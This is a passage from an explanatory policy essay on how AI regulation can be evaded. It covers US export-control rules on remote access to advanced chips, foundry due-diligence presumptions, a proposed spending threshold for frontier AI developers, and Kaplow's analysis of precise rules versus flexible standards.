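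A customer could try to split its work among several data centres, each below the limit. The rule therefore adds up access across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Ten centres without such links could each provide 757 H100s. Cutting the links would seriously hamper a company training one large model, because its chips must constantly exchange results. It would matter much less to a company answering customers' questions or generating training data, since separate groups of chips can do those jobs independently.

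Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator must add together the access it gives to separate restricted customers. If it need not, one large data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 757 H100s each. The total includes only chips that meet the existing technical definition, so a rule about use can have the same gaps as that definition. A chip designed to fall just outside it, as Nvidia designed the H20, would not count.

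BIS also reads a second test into its 2023 rule, under which an exporter needs a licence if a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements, as these examples with H100s show.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips serving one Chinese company | More than 12 million TPP? | More than 50% of the computing power? |
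|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 750 | no | yes |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | yes | no |
| 20,000 | 750 | no | no |

Either test alone is enough to require a licence, so the small data centre and the large one in the second row both need attention. Only the arrangement in the last row passes both tests. BIS says the 50% test has applied since 2023 and advises companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable".

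### What a seller has to know

A rule about users depends on information that sellers may prefer not to have. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, but a seller who asks few questions can still argue that it didn't know. The 2026 rule makes that argument harder by requiring the seller to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale.

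The ownership checks are meant to stop a Chinese company from renting the chips through a new firm, such as a subsidiary in Singapore or a spin-off of its AI division. A subsidiary fails the test because its ultimate parent is still in China. A spin-off with a new parent elsewhere may still be under Chinese control, so officials want sellers to look beyond formal ownership.

The rule may still apply when a customer uses an intermediary. It also covers computing power for a firm outside the restricted countries if that firm trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 2,000 H100s and sells access to its model to a retailer in Shanghai. The data centre may need to know about the retailer, even though the two have no contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to amend their contracts to get such information.

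The restriction also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the limit, the change needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this applies to equipment already installed. Existing arrangements that provide a "significant volume" of computing power need a licence by 17 February 2027. A redesign rule like the one that covered the A100 had no comparable way to deal with changes after the sale.

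Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the seller reports them, because officials don't regard them as the same security threat. Their makers must have designed them only for that purpose, and their operators must use them for nothing else. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A company that secretly trained a chatbot on exempt chips would break the rule, but an outsider could detect this only by seeing the software or its records. According to National Law Review, the new rule's text also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported.

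### Who designed the chip

Chinese companies could also design their own chips and hire a factory abroad to make them. The factory then had to decide whether the finished chip would exceed the US performance limits. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS explained why this was difficult. A customer could misstate the chip's performance, and its contract could prevent the factory from studying the design. It could also order a chip with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors, the count at which the factory was supposed to become suspicious, and have another firm package it into a more powerful product.

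The January 2025 rule responded by presuming that certain advanced chips were restricted. A factory could overcome the presumption if the designer was on an approved list or met the conditions for an "authorized" designer. It could also use one of two technical routes, in which the factory or an approved packaging company confirmed the finished chip's characteristics. BIS preferred measures that these companies could check themselves, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors.

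In November 2026, officials closed the two technical routes to designers they considered a higher risk. These designers are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China, certain other restricted countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They now generally have to be approved or authorised. The restriction applies to a Chinese-owned firm in Taiwan because of its ownership, although Taiwan is an acceptable location. It also applies to an independent start-up in Malaysia because of its location, even if the start-up has no connection with China.

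This makes it harder to evade the rule by adjusting the design, but it also catches harmless firms. The rule separately requires a licence for restricted data-centre chips, whatever their destination, if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Some designers could once have used a small transistor count to help show that their chips were harmless, and a company's nationality is weaker evidence about any particular chip.

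### Regulating the large developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legal duties for AI companies should depend mainly on the developer. Their illustrative legal text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They would accept a different sum, or a threshold that counts only spending on computing power.

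They first argue that training compute has been a weak proxy since reasoning models arrived. They also say it is hard to define. For example, a legislature has to decide whether to count failed training runs, and what to do when one model discovers a method that makes another cheaper to train. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever calculation kept a model below the threshold.

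A legal trigger based on tests for dangerous capabilities avoids some of these problems, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that it would discourage companies from running the tests, since a bad result would bring a model under the law. A spending trigger removes that disincentive because a company's duties don't depend on its test results.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that no measurement of a model would reveal. A company might fail to protect a new training method from theft, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or have two models that are more dangerous together than either is alone. A law aimed at the company could require it to manage such risks as a whole. It could also require regular reports on new capabilities, which would avoid arguments about whether an update had created a new model. They compare this approach with financial regulation, where products change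 quickly and a firm's procedures can matter more than the features of any one product.

Company size can be a good metric for resisting evasion because AI companies, like the banks mentioned earlier, usually want to grow. But owners do limit growth when they give up little by staying small. Economists found an unusual number of French companies with 49 employees, just below the point at which a group of labour rules begins to apply. An AI developer that had to cut its research budget from $3 billion to $1 billion would give up far more than a company that goes without a 50th employee.

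### Spin-offs, rented compute and small teams

A developer could try to get under the $1 billion limit by splitting up. For example, a company that spends $1.5 billion could create two subsidiaries that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to disregard such splits. Banking law combines companies under common control, and labour law can treat several businesses as one employer. They expect artificial splits to be especially obvious among frontier companies, of which they estimate there are five to ten in the United States.

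That covers subsidiaries, although their sample definition refers only to an "individual or entity" and would need to say that related companies count together, as California's law does with revenue. A true spin-off is harder to cover. If two laboratories have different owners and share neither models nor staff, each loses access to half the original programme, so the split is partly real compliance. If they keep exchanging training methods under a contract, they may keep most of the capability without common control. A regulator would then have to decide how much cooperation makes two companies one developer.

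Renting computers doesn't help a developer avoid a spending limit, because rental payments count as spending, but paying in another form could. A cloud company might give a laboratory computing time in return for shares, or train the model itself and license it to the laboratory. The law could deal with the first arrangement by counting computing time at its market value, and with the second by counting spending on joint projects against both partners.

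A company could also train a large model without reaching the spending limit. At $2 for an hour on an H100, the price assumed earlier for the state laws, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $112 million. A company with a research budget of $900 million could spend half of it on salaries and experiments and still afford a training run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The state laws' compute condition would cover that model, but the proposed spending trigger would not. As computing becomes cheaper, companies will be able to buy more of it for $1 billion.

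The biggest gap is that a spending limit misses small, capable teams. DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 would cost about $5.6 million at the same price, roughly half a per cent of the limit. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of owning a large computing cluster, so building such a company from nothing would cost more. But another team could start with a model whose weights anyone can download, or distil a larger one, and spend much less than the original developer did. Such a team would stay well below the threshold without trying to evade it.

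Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection. If dangerous capabilities spread to many models behind the frontier, they think regulating large developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the remaining models. Their proposal also concerns general-purpose AI, so the specialised virology or DNA models discussed in the last section could fall outside it however much their developers spend. A law could close part of the gap by covering developers that pass either the spending limit or a compute threshold, an option they mention, but it would still miss cheap models whose developers pass neither.

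### The price of flexible definitions

In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes precise laws from flexible ones by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because drivers know the limit before they set out, while a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. A definition can combine the two, as the remote-access rule does with its limit of 12 million TPP and its vaguer "significant volume".

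Kaplow's main point is that a rule costs more to write, while a standard costs more each time someone has to apply it. The basic comparison can be put as follows:

a rule is cheaper when: number of applications > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ extra cost of each application under the standard

Suppose a precise rule costs $5 million more to write than a flexible standard, but each decision under the standard costs an extra $10,000 in legal advice and officials' time. The rule is cheaper overall if people apply it more than 500 times. This favours numerical rules for routine chip exports and flexible standards for rare events such as a chemical attack. It also makes standards more practical for a few large AI developers than for every business that uses AI.

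Evasion changes the calculation because officials may have to rewrite the rule. If designers get around it every year, the extra $5 million is an annual cost, and the rule is cheaper only if people apply it more than 500 times a year. Products that escape the rule can also do harm while officials revise it. A standard can cover a new design immediately, but only if officials notice the design and can persuade a court that it meets the definition.

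The uncertainty also burdens the people subject to a standard. A cautious company may abandon a lawful sale or buy expensive advice, while a bold one goes ahead and hopes that officials won't object. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that, under the remote-access rule, BIS has not explained which factors it will use to review data-centre licences, or what happens to an operator that applies but doesn't receive one within the 90 days. An operator that has already promised capacity to a Chinese customer must make decisions before it knows the answers.

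Flexible definitions also leave more power with officials. Under the new rule, BIS can notify individual companies that they need licences for particular shipments. This is faster than issuing another general rule, but competitors may not know what standard BIS applied. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions whether existing law gives BIS the authority to control remote computing in all the ways the rule describes. BIS had supported a bill to expand its powers, but Congress has not passed it. If a court finds that BIS lacks this authority, a definition could fail even if it is hard for companies to evade.

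Purpose-based laws have also overreached. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention copied the treaty's broad definition, whose wording covered an unlisted nerve agent but also seemed to cover a domestic dispute. Federal prosecutors used the law against Carol Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the door handles and letterbox of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn on the victim's thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out Bond's conviction under that law because Congress had not clearly meant to turn such a local crime into a chemical-weapons case.

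Rule-makers can reduce these burdens by pairing a broad definition with a technical list. The chemical schedules list the substances that bring routine paperwork, while the general purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals that someone intends as weapons. Most manufacturers can therefore plan their work without asking a lawyer how their intent would be judged. The list needn't include every possible weapon, because unlisted weapons are still illegal, but it must be updated with new agents if inspectors are to look for them.

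A list of exemptions can also provide certainty. Approved chip designers know that factories can accept their orders without a new investigation, while a new firm stays under the presumption until it qualifies. Such a list is harder to evade than a list of prohibited designers, because a company can't escape the presumption by changing its name. It is also harder on newcomers, who have to qualify before they can compete. For AI developers, a regulator could publish examples of company structures and research agreements that it would count together, and offer a binding answer within a fixed time to anyone with an unusual case. Firms would then know more about their duties without being given a new threshold to stay just below.
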